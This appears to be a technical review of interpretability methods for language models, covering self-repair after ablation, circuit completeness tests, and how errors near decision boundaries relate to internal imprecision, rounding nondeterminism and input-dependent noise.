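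The first clear case came from the task with Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Three heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the margin between the names fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. They suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts.

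McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not required for this behaviour, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. They used 1,209 factual prompts and resample-ablated one layer at a time. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer with the total change in that logit after ablation. The total change was usually smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers, which would tend to make the total change larger.

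After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the logit of the leading answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A small formula shows why a null result is ambiguous. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the contribution of the component under test and f is the response of later layers. If f always equals −x, the later layers cancel whatever x contributes, so y is always zero and x never influences it. If f is zero in the intact network but supplies the missing value when x is ablated, y keeps its normal value, even though x supplied all of it before the ablation. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases.

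Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers and special prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models from several families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

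Part of the effect comes from normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream before the final multiplication. Let S be the scale that the stream is divided by in the ordinary run and S′ the scale after the ablation. If nothing else changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution

Removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller, so S/S′ is above 1 and every remaining contribution grows. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change of scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. This mechanism matters less for errors than it seems, because it multiplies the whole margin by a positive number and so cannot by itself change which answer has the highest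 logit.

Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP effect to individual neurons. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few such neurons did much of the repair on any one token, but different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in a small 2023 model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

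### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. In their view, the later neuron in the last example is typical. Components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in the intact network, and the ablation releases that opposition.

One study tested how four language models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged factual statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the verdicts.

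The first step is to put every possible replacement for a core neuron's activation on one scale. Let a(x) be its activation on a statement, a(x′) its activation on the partner, a_mid the midpoint between them, and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). A dose λ sets the activation to

a(λ) = a_mid − (λ/2) · Δ

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its ordinary value, at λ = −1 it has its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it favors neither verdict. Solving for λ gives the dose that any replacement value *v* delivers:

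λ(v) = 2(a_mid − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so a_mid is 4 and Δ is −4 on the true statement. Zero ablation then gives a dose of λ = 2 · 4/(−4) = −2 on the true statement, which moves the neuron's output well past its value on the false one. On the false statement, Δ is +4 and the dose is +2, so zeroing the neuron doubles its signal. Mean ablation with an average of 5 gives a dose of +0.5 on the true statement, which leaves half the signal in place. In the real models, mean ablation delivered doses as large as 5.1 on some pairs. A researcher who uses a standard ablation therefore doesn't choose the dose, which varies from prompt to prompt.

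The second step measures what a later direction contributes at each dose. With the core held at λ, the researcher replaces that direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core is held at the mirror-image dose. The resulting loss of margin is the direction's contribution, E. It is positive if the direction supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues propose that E follows a straight line:

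E(λ) = own + γ · λ

The intercept, own, is the part of the direction's contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and it may differ between true and false statements. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction is coupled to the core. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight.

For one neuron in the Gemma model, the fitted line on true statements is E = −0.33 − 0.73λ. The neuron lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact network (λ = 1) and by 0.33 when the core is neutral (λ = 0), but raises it by 0.40 when the core is reversed (λ = −1). A researcher who ablated the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by about 0.73 and might call the neuron a backup, although the coefficients never changed.

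### How well the line fits

Of 81 later directions, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. This shows only that their contributions depend on the core. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the law, but a direction that switched on abruptly would also have a nonzero slope.

The evidence for a straight line comes from testing it at doses the fit had not used. Each line was fitted at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then compared with contributions measured at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a direction's range. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should do fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements cut the squared error, weighted by measurement precision, to about a quarter of the straight line's, and a quadratic curve cut it to about a sixth,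 so the true response is slightly but detectably bent. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off and the straight-line law fails, which matters because ordinary ablations often deliver doses outside the range from −1 to +1.

The researchers picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays among them may not hold for the rest of the network. All the main results also come from one task and one token position.

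They also tested the account on the GPT-2 circuit. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest, with a slope of −0.89, was a head that earlier researchers had identified as suppressing the leading name. The next strongest, a backup name mover, had a slope of only −0.13.

### Removing the backups too

Researchers can look for backup components by measuring how a component's importance changes when others are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablate each candidate once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen primary set, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. Irrelevant heads score about zero, as do heads that are equally important in both conditions.

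They prove that this second measurement can be necessary. In a network they construct, a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone. No score based on those measurements can distinguish the two, but they differ once the primary set is removed.

In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each separately. The ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

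Gong and colleagues also checked that the result did not come from damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. With these as the primary set, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. In another test, they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which shows that part of the repair passes through the backups.

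The method's results are weaker elsewhere. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12. It also needs a starting primary set, so it cannot find an overdetermined pair when the researcher suspects neither member.

### Whether anything switches on

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant components that the ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues see a coupling that already existed before the ablation. Some of this disagreement is about terminology, because Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight requires only a negative slope. A counterweight can therefore support the right answer in the intact network and support it more strongly after the ablation, as the GPT-2 backups appear to do.

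A fixed coupling between two heads can produce all the main signs of a backup, even though nothing switches on. Suppose head A contributes 2 to the margin, and head B contributes 2 minus 0.75 times A's contribution, which is 0.5. The margin is then 2.5. Removing A raises B's contribution to 2, so the margin falls by only 0.5. Removing B also lowers it by 0.5. Removing both lowers it by 2.5, which is 2.5 times the sum of the separate losses. Holding B at its original 0.5 after removing A would prevent the repair. Joint ablation and holding heads fixed can therefore locate repair, but they cannot show whether it comes from a fixed coupling or a backup that switches on.

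The decisive case would be a component with almost no coupling to the core near λ = +1 that becomes active only after a large loss. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and accept that they have not ruled it out. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component is possible, but the GPT-2 backups are not an example, because they already contribute 0.57 before any ablation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide repair into separate amounts, using the same kind of prompt. They ablate heads that retrieve the correct name and account for the loss of margin exactly:

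H = D − R − B − N

Here H is the loss at the output and D is the direct contribution removed. R is the amount by which known suppressing heads reduce their opposition, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger 2019 model, produced 0.97 logits of repair. R accounted for 0.32 of this and B for 0.51, so reduced opposition from the known suppressing heads explains about a third of the repair. That doesn't refute the dose account, because B also includes heads with a fixed negative coupling and any MLP neurons that reduce their opposition.

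They then held some of the later heads at their original outputs in Pythia, a 2023 model family. The table gives averages in logits, and a negative loss means the margin rose.

| Model size | Contribution removed | Loss with later heads free | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
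| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Backup heads and release from suppression both contribute to the repair, but their shares depend on the model. In the two smallest models, most of the loss appears only when the suppressing heads are held fixed along with the backup heads, so release matters most there. In the largest model, holding the backup heads fixed has a larger effect than also holding the suppressing heads. The larger models also repaired much less overall, so a null result in a small model does not reliably predict the result in a large one.

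The dispute affects how we explain errors. An explanation should include a coupling that was active during the original run, because it helped determine the margin, but not a pathway that only the ablation activated.

### When removed parts cancel

The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once, which can cause the opposite mistake. The network's answer may stay the same because the ablated contributions cancel out.

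Suppose a network has a margin of +1.0. The proposed circuit contributes +1.0, and four components outside it contribute +2.0, +0.6, −1.5 and −1.1, which sum to zero. Ablating all four leaves the margin at +1.0, so the circuit looks like the whole explanation. But ablating only the first makes the margin −1.0. On another input the four might not cancel, and the network could make an error that the circuit alone would not make. This risk is greater when an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that preserves the answer, because it can preserve the answer by leaving out components whose contributions cancel.

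A better test ablates different subsets of the components outside the circuit. If those components are irrelevant, the answer should stay correct whichever subset is ablated. In the example, four of the 16 subsets make the answer wrong when ablated, so a few random draws would probably expose the problem. With thousands of components, the harmful combinations may be too rare for random sampling to find. An adversarial test searches for them by giving each outside component an adjustable ablation strength and using gradient ascent to make the output as bad as possible.

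An unrestricted search over ablations can break even a correct circuit by exploiting accidental noise on a particular input. Using the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs reduces this risk. Surviving a thorough search is good evidence for a circuit, but failing is weaker evidence against it, because the search may only have found an off-distribution state.

The GPT-2 circuit shows how much the choice of subsets matters. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler version that omitted the backup heads and two heads that push against the correct name. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the simpler version came within 0.1 of the full model's margin of 3.56, while their own circuit missed by 0.46. The omitted heads push in opposite directions, so cancellation may explain part of the simpler version's good score.

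They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The simpler circuit failed even with randomly chosen heads. Their own circuit passed with random choices and with whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the mismatch worse, found sets that produced a gap of 3.09 (87% of the original margin), larger than any gap found by random sampling.

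### What each result says about an error

When an error survives the ablation of a component, removing that component was not enough to correct the error while the rest of the network could adjust. The component may still have contributed to the error. Suppose the nearest-noun head contributes −1.2 to the margin of "are", a later counterweight responds with +1.1, and everything else contributes −0.4, for a total of −0.5. Removing the head also removes the counterweight's response, so the margin rises only to −0.4 and the model still writes "is". Holding the counterweight at its original output would raise the margin to +0.7 and reveal the head's effect. The small rise from removing the head alone shows that the intact network had already offset most of that effect.

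A researcher needs more than one null result to conclude that a component does not cause an error. The component's direct contribution should be small, the error should persist when the component is removed and later components are held fixed, and removing the component together with its likely duplicates should correct no more errors than removing the duplicates alone. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the combinations tested.

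If the ablation does correct the error, the component affected the answer on that prompt, but it may not have been pushing towards the wrong one. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the heads that Gupta and colleagues removed had been contributing 0.795 logits in favor of the correct name, yet the average margin rose by 0.226 without them. On a prompt where the model was wrong by less than that, such a removal could correct the answer even though the heads had directly favored the correct name. Before attributing an error to a component, a researcher should therefore check the sign of its direct contribution and, if that was positive or close to zero, find the later component through which it caused the error.

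## Errors near a decision boundary

An intervention most easily changes the answers that a model gave by a small margin, so the errors that disappear in an ablation experiment will often be ones close to a decision boundary. Many errors lie there, but they have many different causes, and "close to the boundary" has at least three meanings. An error's closeness to the boundary is therefore not enough reason to attribute it to an imprecise internal estimate and look for the component responsible.

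### Three distances

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked language models many questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. These two numbers differ by less than 2%, so the question is close to the decision boundary when distance is measured by their ratio. Calculating this distance doesn't require running a model.

A second distance is measured along a direction in the network's activations. A researcher trains a linear probe to predict from the activations which number is larger, then measures how far each activation is from the probe's decision boundary. A third distance, the model's margin, depends only on the scores of the possible answers.

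These distances can disagree. In seven open models from 2023 to 2025 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, probes identified the larger number in 93–99% of questions, but the models' own answers were right in only 50–70%. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, so their errors had little to do with how close the numbers were. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models answered after one worked example, while the probes used prompts without one.

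Different probes also give different internal distances. When Yuchi and colleagues used a probe to estimate each number separately and compared the two estimates, accuracy fell to chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. A probe trained directly on the comparison did much better in four of the seven models.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a similar mismatch between internal distance and behaviour. In both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the distance between the activations for two numbers depended on their ratio. Llama could compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" once they differed by about 20%, but Mistral showed no comparable threshold. Activations for durations and lengths followed the same pattern in both models, yet the models compared these quantities no better than chance.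 In Llama's early layers, shifting activations along the magnitude direction had 4.1 times the effect of shifting them along random directions. In the later layers, where activations followed the ratio pattern most closely, it had only 1.2 times the effect.

A model can have a good internal estimate and still make an error because its final matrix does not convert that estimate into the right word. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that this explains many counting errors. When the model had to output a digit, retraining only the matrix rows that produce digits raised accuracy to between 61% and 100% on four tasks. Accuracy on free text stayed at 0%, so the final matrix cannot be the only problem.

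### Why errors tend to have small margins

If the model's own scores define the boundary, saying that errors lie near it is close to circular. Suppose the margins on a test are normally distributed with a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% fall below zero, and those are the errors. Their average margin is −0.37, compared with +2.06 for the correct answers. The errors are much closer to zero only because they come from the tail of the distribution, and this would be true whatever made the margins vary.

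The statement can still be false. A model may make errors with large negative margins, which a slightly imprecise estimate is unlikely to explain. But we would expect most errors in a fairly accurate model to have small margins, so finding them is weak evidence about the cause.

Distance measured in the task's own quantity avoids this circularity, because the researcher sets it before running the model. Distance along an internal direction avoids it if the researcher trained the probe on the correct answers, but not if they trained it on the model's own answers.

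### How imprecision produces errors at the boundary

Let *d* be the true distance from the threshold in the task's own quantity, positive on one side and negative on the other. Suppose the network's estimate is d + e, where *e* is normally distributed around zero with spread (standard deviation) *s*, and the network answers according to the sign of its estimate. When *d* is positive, it makes an error if *e* is below −d. The normal curve is symmetric, so the same reasoning works on the other side, and

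error rate at distance |d| = Q(|d|/s)

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. With s = 1, the error rate is 42% at a distance of 0.2, 16% at 1 and 0.1% at 3.

The pattern doesn't depend on *e* following a normal curve. If *e* is equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero, with the same standard deviation of 1, the rates are 44%, 21% and 0%. Almost any disturbance that is usually small will mainly reverse the answers closest to the threshold.

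We also can't determine from the error rates where the disturbance comes from. Suppose one head reads a number with spread 0.6 and a later layer adds an independent error with spread 0.8. The total spread is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. The error rates would be exactly the same if the two values were swapped, or if one component had the whole spread of 1. Errors concentrated at the boundary could therefore come from imprecision in any component that contributes to the estimate, or from causes unrelated to the estimate.

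### What the full error curve adds

Plotting the error rate at every distance on both sides of the threshold is much more informative. The table shows these rates for four networks that follow the formula above with different settings. In the last column, the network ignores *d* on 4% of inputs and gets half of those wrong.

| True distance *d* | Spread 1 | Spread 2 | Spread 1, threshold at +0.5 | Spread 1, ignores *d* on 4% of inputs |
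|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 7% | 0.02% | 2% |
| −1 | 16% | 31% | 7% | 17% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 46% | 24% | 42% |
| +0.2 | 42% | 46% | 62% | 42% |
| +1 | 16% | 31% | 31% | 17% |
| +3 | 0.1% | 7% | 0.6% | 2% |

The width of the curve measures precision, as does Llama's threshold of about 20%. A lopsided curve suggests a misplaced decision threshold. At +0.2, the network with its decision threshold at +0.5 is wrong more than half the time, which symmetric noise around the right threshold cannot cause. A researcher who plots only the absolute distance averages the two sides and gets error rates of 43% at 0.2 and 19% at 1, which looks like slightly lower precision.

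An error rate that stays above zero far from the boundary suggests a different failure. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a clear case in counting. If a model's count were only imprecise, most wrong answers should be off by one or two. On lists too long for it to count reliably, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a number exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. It got the last digit right in 49 of 56 answers but the whole number right in only nine. The wrong answers were far from the correct count in value but often differed from it in only one digit, so whether an error is close to the boundary can depend on which quantity is measured.

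A rule that ignores some of the information produces steps or flat bands in the error rate. The simplest example is a rule that always chooses the second number, which is wrong whenever that number is smaller and never when it is larger, no matter how far apart the two numbers are.

Averaging can make the errors of a deterministic rule look like the effect of noise. Suppose a network compares two-digit numbers by their tens digits alone and picks the first number when those digits match. If the last digits are evenly spread and the numbers appear in random order, its error rate falls steadily from 45% for numbers that differ by 1 to 5% for a difference of 9, and is zero for differences of 10 or more. Splitting the questions by whether the tens digits match shows that the error rate is 50% when they match and 0% when they don't.

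### Errors that look like noise but follow a rule

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found something similar in real models. They asked seven models which of two quantities was larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. They measured the distance between the quantities as the difference between their logarithms after conversion to a common unit, which in this example is log₁₀(1.10) − log₁₀(1.20), or about −0.04. Accuracy was high at large distances and fell sharply as the distance approached zero, as it would if the models converted both quantities to a common unit and compared them imprecisely.

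They then tried to use various features of the question to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a 2025 model, they fitted linear formulas to metric lengths and tested them on new questions. The table gives the share of variance each formula explained. The "near the boundary" column covers questions where the two quantities differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

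| Information in the formula | All questions | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Size of each quantity in a common unit | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The 2.2% makes the true distance look like a worse predictor than it is, because the distance hardly varies among questions so close to the boundary. The 76.3% is more important because it means that two simple facts about the question predict most of the variation in the model's preference where its errors are most common, so most of that variation is not random.

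The numeral and the unit must conflict whenever the units differ and the quantities are nearly equal. In 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger numeral belongs to the smaller unit. A model that gives more weight to the unit will correctly choose 1.2 m over 110 cm, but it will also wrongly choose 1.2 m over 130 cm. Its accuracy averages about 50% across both sides of the boundary.

Sasaki and colleagues also found directions inside the model for the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. Swapping activity along these directions changed the answer as predicted more often than swapping along directions for the full quantities. This weakens the simplest explanation, that the model makes a single imprecise comparison, though Sasaki and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

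### Error rates, not error counts

A claim that most errors lie near the boundary may be true only because most inputs do. The next table uses two made-up tests.

| Distance from boundary | Test 1: errors / inputs | Error rate | Test 2: errors / inputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80 / 800 | 10% | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| Middle | 15 / 150 | 10% | 32 / 200 | 16% |
| Far | 5 / 50 | 10% | 35 / 1,750 | 2% |

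In test 1, 80% of the errors are near the boundary, although distance from the boundary makes no difference to the error rate. In test 2, 23% of the errors are near the boundary, but an input near it is 20 times as likely to produce an error as an input far away.

Natural data can easily be this uneven. Two random digits, for instance, are ten times as likely to add up to 9 (just short of a carry) as to 0. Sasaki and colleagues avoided the problem by testing 277 or 278 questions in each of 18 ranges of distance.

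### What noise means in a deterministic network

In the formula above, *e* is random, although the network itself is deterministic. Three different things can play the part of *e*.

**Sampling randomness.** Chat systems often choose the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. If only two answers are plausible and the correct one leads by a margin of *m* logits, sampling at the standard setting gives the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + eᵐ), where *e* ≈ 2.718. That is 45% for a margin of 0.2, 27% for 1 and 5% for 3. Sampling alone therefore concentrates errors at small margins, even though it happens after the network has computed its scores. Greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, removes this source of error.

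Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that this format can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each result rounds back down to 1.

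The software that runs a model on graphics processors adds numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests it processes together. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits alone than in a batch, which can change the chosen token when the top scores are nearly tied. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often the chosen token changed under greedy decoding in five models from 2024 and 2025. It changed at 0.3–1.3% of tokens, counting only those up to the first difference between two runs. In four of the models, the replacement was always among the three highest-scoring tokens. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about 10% of the replacements were outside the top 50, so near-ties do not explain every change.

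A single changed token can greatly affect a long answer because every later token depends on it. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One 2025 reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 but did not vary in a 32-bit format.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, show that small rounding differences can change a model's choice when its top two tokens are nearly tied. They ran a 2024 model with half a billion parameters on 32,640 token choices, first alone and then in batches of 32, which alters the rounding. Batching changed 62 choices, and in all 62 the top two tokens had been less than 0.05 logits apart. Only 4.3% of all the choices were that close. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing. The rounding differences had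 no connection with what the model was computing, yet they changed only choices near the decision boundary.

In another of their tests, the model faced the same choices in three number formats. No choices changed in a 32-bit format, 45 changed in a 16-bit format, and 320 changed in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format. The typical disturbance was eight times as large in bfloat16 as in the finer 16-bit format, and about seven times as many choices changed, which is roughly what the error formula predicts. If inputs are spread evenly around a boundary, the expected number of errors is proportional to *s*, because the area under Q(|d|/s) is proportional to *s*.

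Even these differences aren't random in the usual sense. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe them as a small set of arithmetic paths, since batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics. In a separate test, the rounding effect disappeared when every input was 512 tokens long. An ablation should therefore run the original and altered models with the same batch size, input length and number format. Otherwise, rounding may account for some of the corrected errors.

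**Fixed, input-dependent error.** Most of what researchers call internal noise is neither sampling nor rounding, and it varies only with the input. One possible source is interference between features. A network can store more features than its vectors have dimensions, but their directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. If x₁ is the value of the feature that a later layer reads, the layer receives

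x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + …

where x₂, x₃ and so on are the other active features and each *c* is the overlap between that feature's direction and the first one's. With 25 other features of size 1, overlaps of 0.1 and random signs, the unwanted part has a spread of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. It looks random across inputs because different inputs activate different features.

Other fixed errors come from what a family of models learned in training, and they don't scatter around the right answer. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models gave wrong counts characteristic of their training family, even on identical prompts.

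In a deterministic network, calling *e* noise therefore means only that *d* does not predict it. Another variable may predict *e*, as the numeral and unit did for Sasaki and colleagues. Researchers should report which variables they included, because errors that look random in one analysis may look regular in an analysis with different variables.

### Repeating the question

Psychologists use the double-pass test to distinguish trial-to-trial scatter from errors that depend on the item. People judge a series of items and later judge the same items again. If they answer an item differently the second time, the item cannot explain the change.

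Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, applied the method to 39 people who decided whether strings of letters were Dutch words. Each person saw one block of 500 strings twice, usually several weeks apart. They modeled each response as depending on how word-like the string is, which is the same both times, and on internal noise, which is new each time. In this model, the percentages of correct and repeated answers together determine the size of the internal noise relative to the variation between strings. They estimated that even a perfect model of how people make these decisions could predict only 83–91% of individual responses. For rare words, people repeated their "word" response only about half the time.

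Suppose a system makes errors on 20% of a set of equally difficult items. If the noise is drawn independently on each pass, two passes are both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, and the second pass repeats 20% of the first pass's errors. If the errors are fixed, both figures are 100%.

Agreement needs a correction for chance, because two accurate passes will mostly agree even if their errors are unrelated. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of people and image classifiers, uses Cohen's kappa for this:

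κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two passes that are each 90% correct should agree on 82% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Differences in difficulty between items can also raise κ without any fixed errors. If half of the items have an error rate of 40% and the other half are never wrong, the overall error rate is still 20%, but agreement rises to 76% and κ to 0.25, even with fresh noise on each pass. Items near a boundary are harder by definition, so researchers should calculate agreement among items at the same distance from it.

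Under greedy decoding and identical conditions, a network gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, so repetition can detect only the effects of sampling and rounding. A more useful test keeps the quantity the same and varies something that should not matter, such as the wording or the names in a problem. If the errors persist across versions of the problem, their cause is something the versions share, perhaps the numbers or a faulty rule. If the errors change, the wording affects the network's estimate or how the network uses it.

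Margins give a finer measure than right and wrong answers. Suppose that, for questions at the same distance from the boundary, the margin is the sum of a constant, a part that depends on the numbers in the question, and an independent part that depends on the wording. If *R* is the correlation between the margins for the same questions in two wordings, the standard deviation due to wording is √(1/R − 1) times that due to the numbers. With R = 0.8, the standard deviation due to wording is half that due to the numbers. Diependaele and colleagues use the same formula to compare the two sources of variation in reaction times.

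How often a classifier gives the same label to altered versions of an input can also show how close the input is to the boundary. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, made many altered versions of an image and counted how often a classifier gave them the same label. If the alterations shift the classifier's internal value by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 1, an image that keeps its label in 84% of versions is 1 unit from the boundary, and one that keeps it in 98% is about 2 units away.

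How well agreement separates a classifier's correct answers from its errors depends heavily on how the images are altered. Pitas and Arbel measured this for one classifier with 50 altered copies of each image, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rotations scored 0.875, but random pixel noise scored only 0.603. Many images must therefore have kept the same wrong label under pixel noise but lost it under rotation.

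For language models, it is hard to find variation that is truly irrelevant. Sasaki and colleagues found that accuracy always dropped near the boundary, but also depended on how they phrased the question and on whether they wrote "m" or "meter". A researcher should therefore subtract each wording's average effect before treating the remaining differences as noise.

### Measuring the separation between neighbouring counts

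A researcher can try to measure precision in the activations instead of inferring it from errors. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for counting in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They hid one to ten short records in passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many there were. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

For each count, they averaged the activations at the position just before the answer over 20 passages. The line from one count's average to the next gives a direction, and they projected the activations from ten new passages per count onto it. Their measure of relative noise is

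η = (spread among passages with the same count) / (distance between the two counts' averages)

If the activations are normally distributed and the threshold lies halfway between the averages, the chance of confusing one count with its neighbour is Q(1/(2η)). This chance is 16% when η is 0.5 and 45% when η is 4.

Relative noise was about eight times as high for the pairs 8–9 and 9–10 as for 1–2 and 2–3. The ratio was 7.9 in Qwen (95% interval 4.8 to 13.6) and 8.6 in Gemma (4.4 to 14.7).

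From the low pairs to the high ones, the distance between the average activations for neighbouring counts fell to 6% of its earlier value in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. The spread of the activations changed much less, falling to 65% in Qwen and rising to 125% in Gemma, so the activations did not become eight times as variable. The models had trouble telling high counts apart mainly because their activations for those counts were so similar. A search for a component that increases the spread at high counts could therefore fail even though the measured loss of precision is real.

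Shan and colleagues conjecture that noise builds up as the model spreads its attention over more records. They say their results show poorer separation but do not establish that noise grows in absolute terms. The spread in their results is between different passages, not between repeated runs of the same one. The analysis was exploratory and reused passages from their other experiments.

They also did not show that the models use these directions to choose an answer. Replacing the last layer's activation at the answer position with one from a prompt with a different count made the model give that prompt's count in 23 of 24 cases for Qwen and all 26 for Gemma, so the information there does affect the answer. But when they pushed activations at the last record along a direction that predicted the running count, Gemma's answers never changed, and when the push was toward a higher count, most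 of Qwen's changed answers were lower.

They also tested whether a simple noise formula could explain the models' accuracy. It assumes that the internal count is normally distributed around the true count *N*, with a spread proportional to *N*, and that the model rounds it to the nearest whole number. The answer is then right when the estimate falls within half a unit of *N*:

accuracy = 1 − 2Q(1/(2s)), with s = N · s₁

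Here s₁ is the spread for a single record. The formula was fitted to the median accuracy of 12 models or pairs of related models at eight passage lengths. It explained 83% of the variance at counts left out of the fit, but its predictions were typically off by 15 percentage points, and Shan and colleagues report systematic departures from it.

In passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. If we choose s₁ to match the 30%, the formula predicts 80% for three records and 15% for twenty, so measured accuracy falls much more abruptly than predicted. If the models' answers were scattered around the right number, some should be correct by luck, so 0% suggests that the models were consistently off in one direction or following a different rule. The largest Gemma model's results are even harder to fit with the formula. With twenty records,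 it was right in none of 30 passages of 5,000 tokens, in 21 of 30 at 8,000 tokens, and in none again at 15,000.

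## What injected noise measures

Researchers can only estimate the noise a network already contains, but they can add noise of a known size and see how the answers change. If adding noise to one component causes many errors, or removes some, this doesn't show that the component's own imprecision causes the network's ordinary errors. The result also depends on how large the added noise is compared with normal activity, how close each answer was to changing, and how strongly later layers respond.

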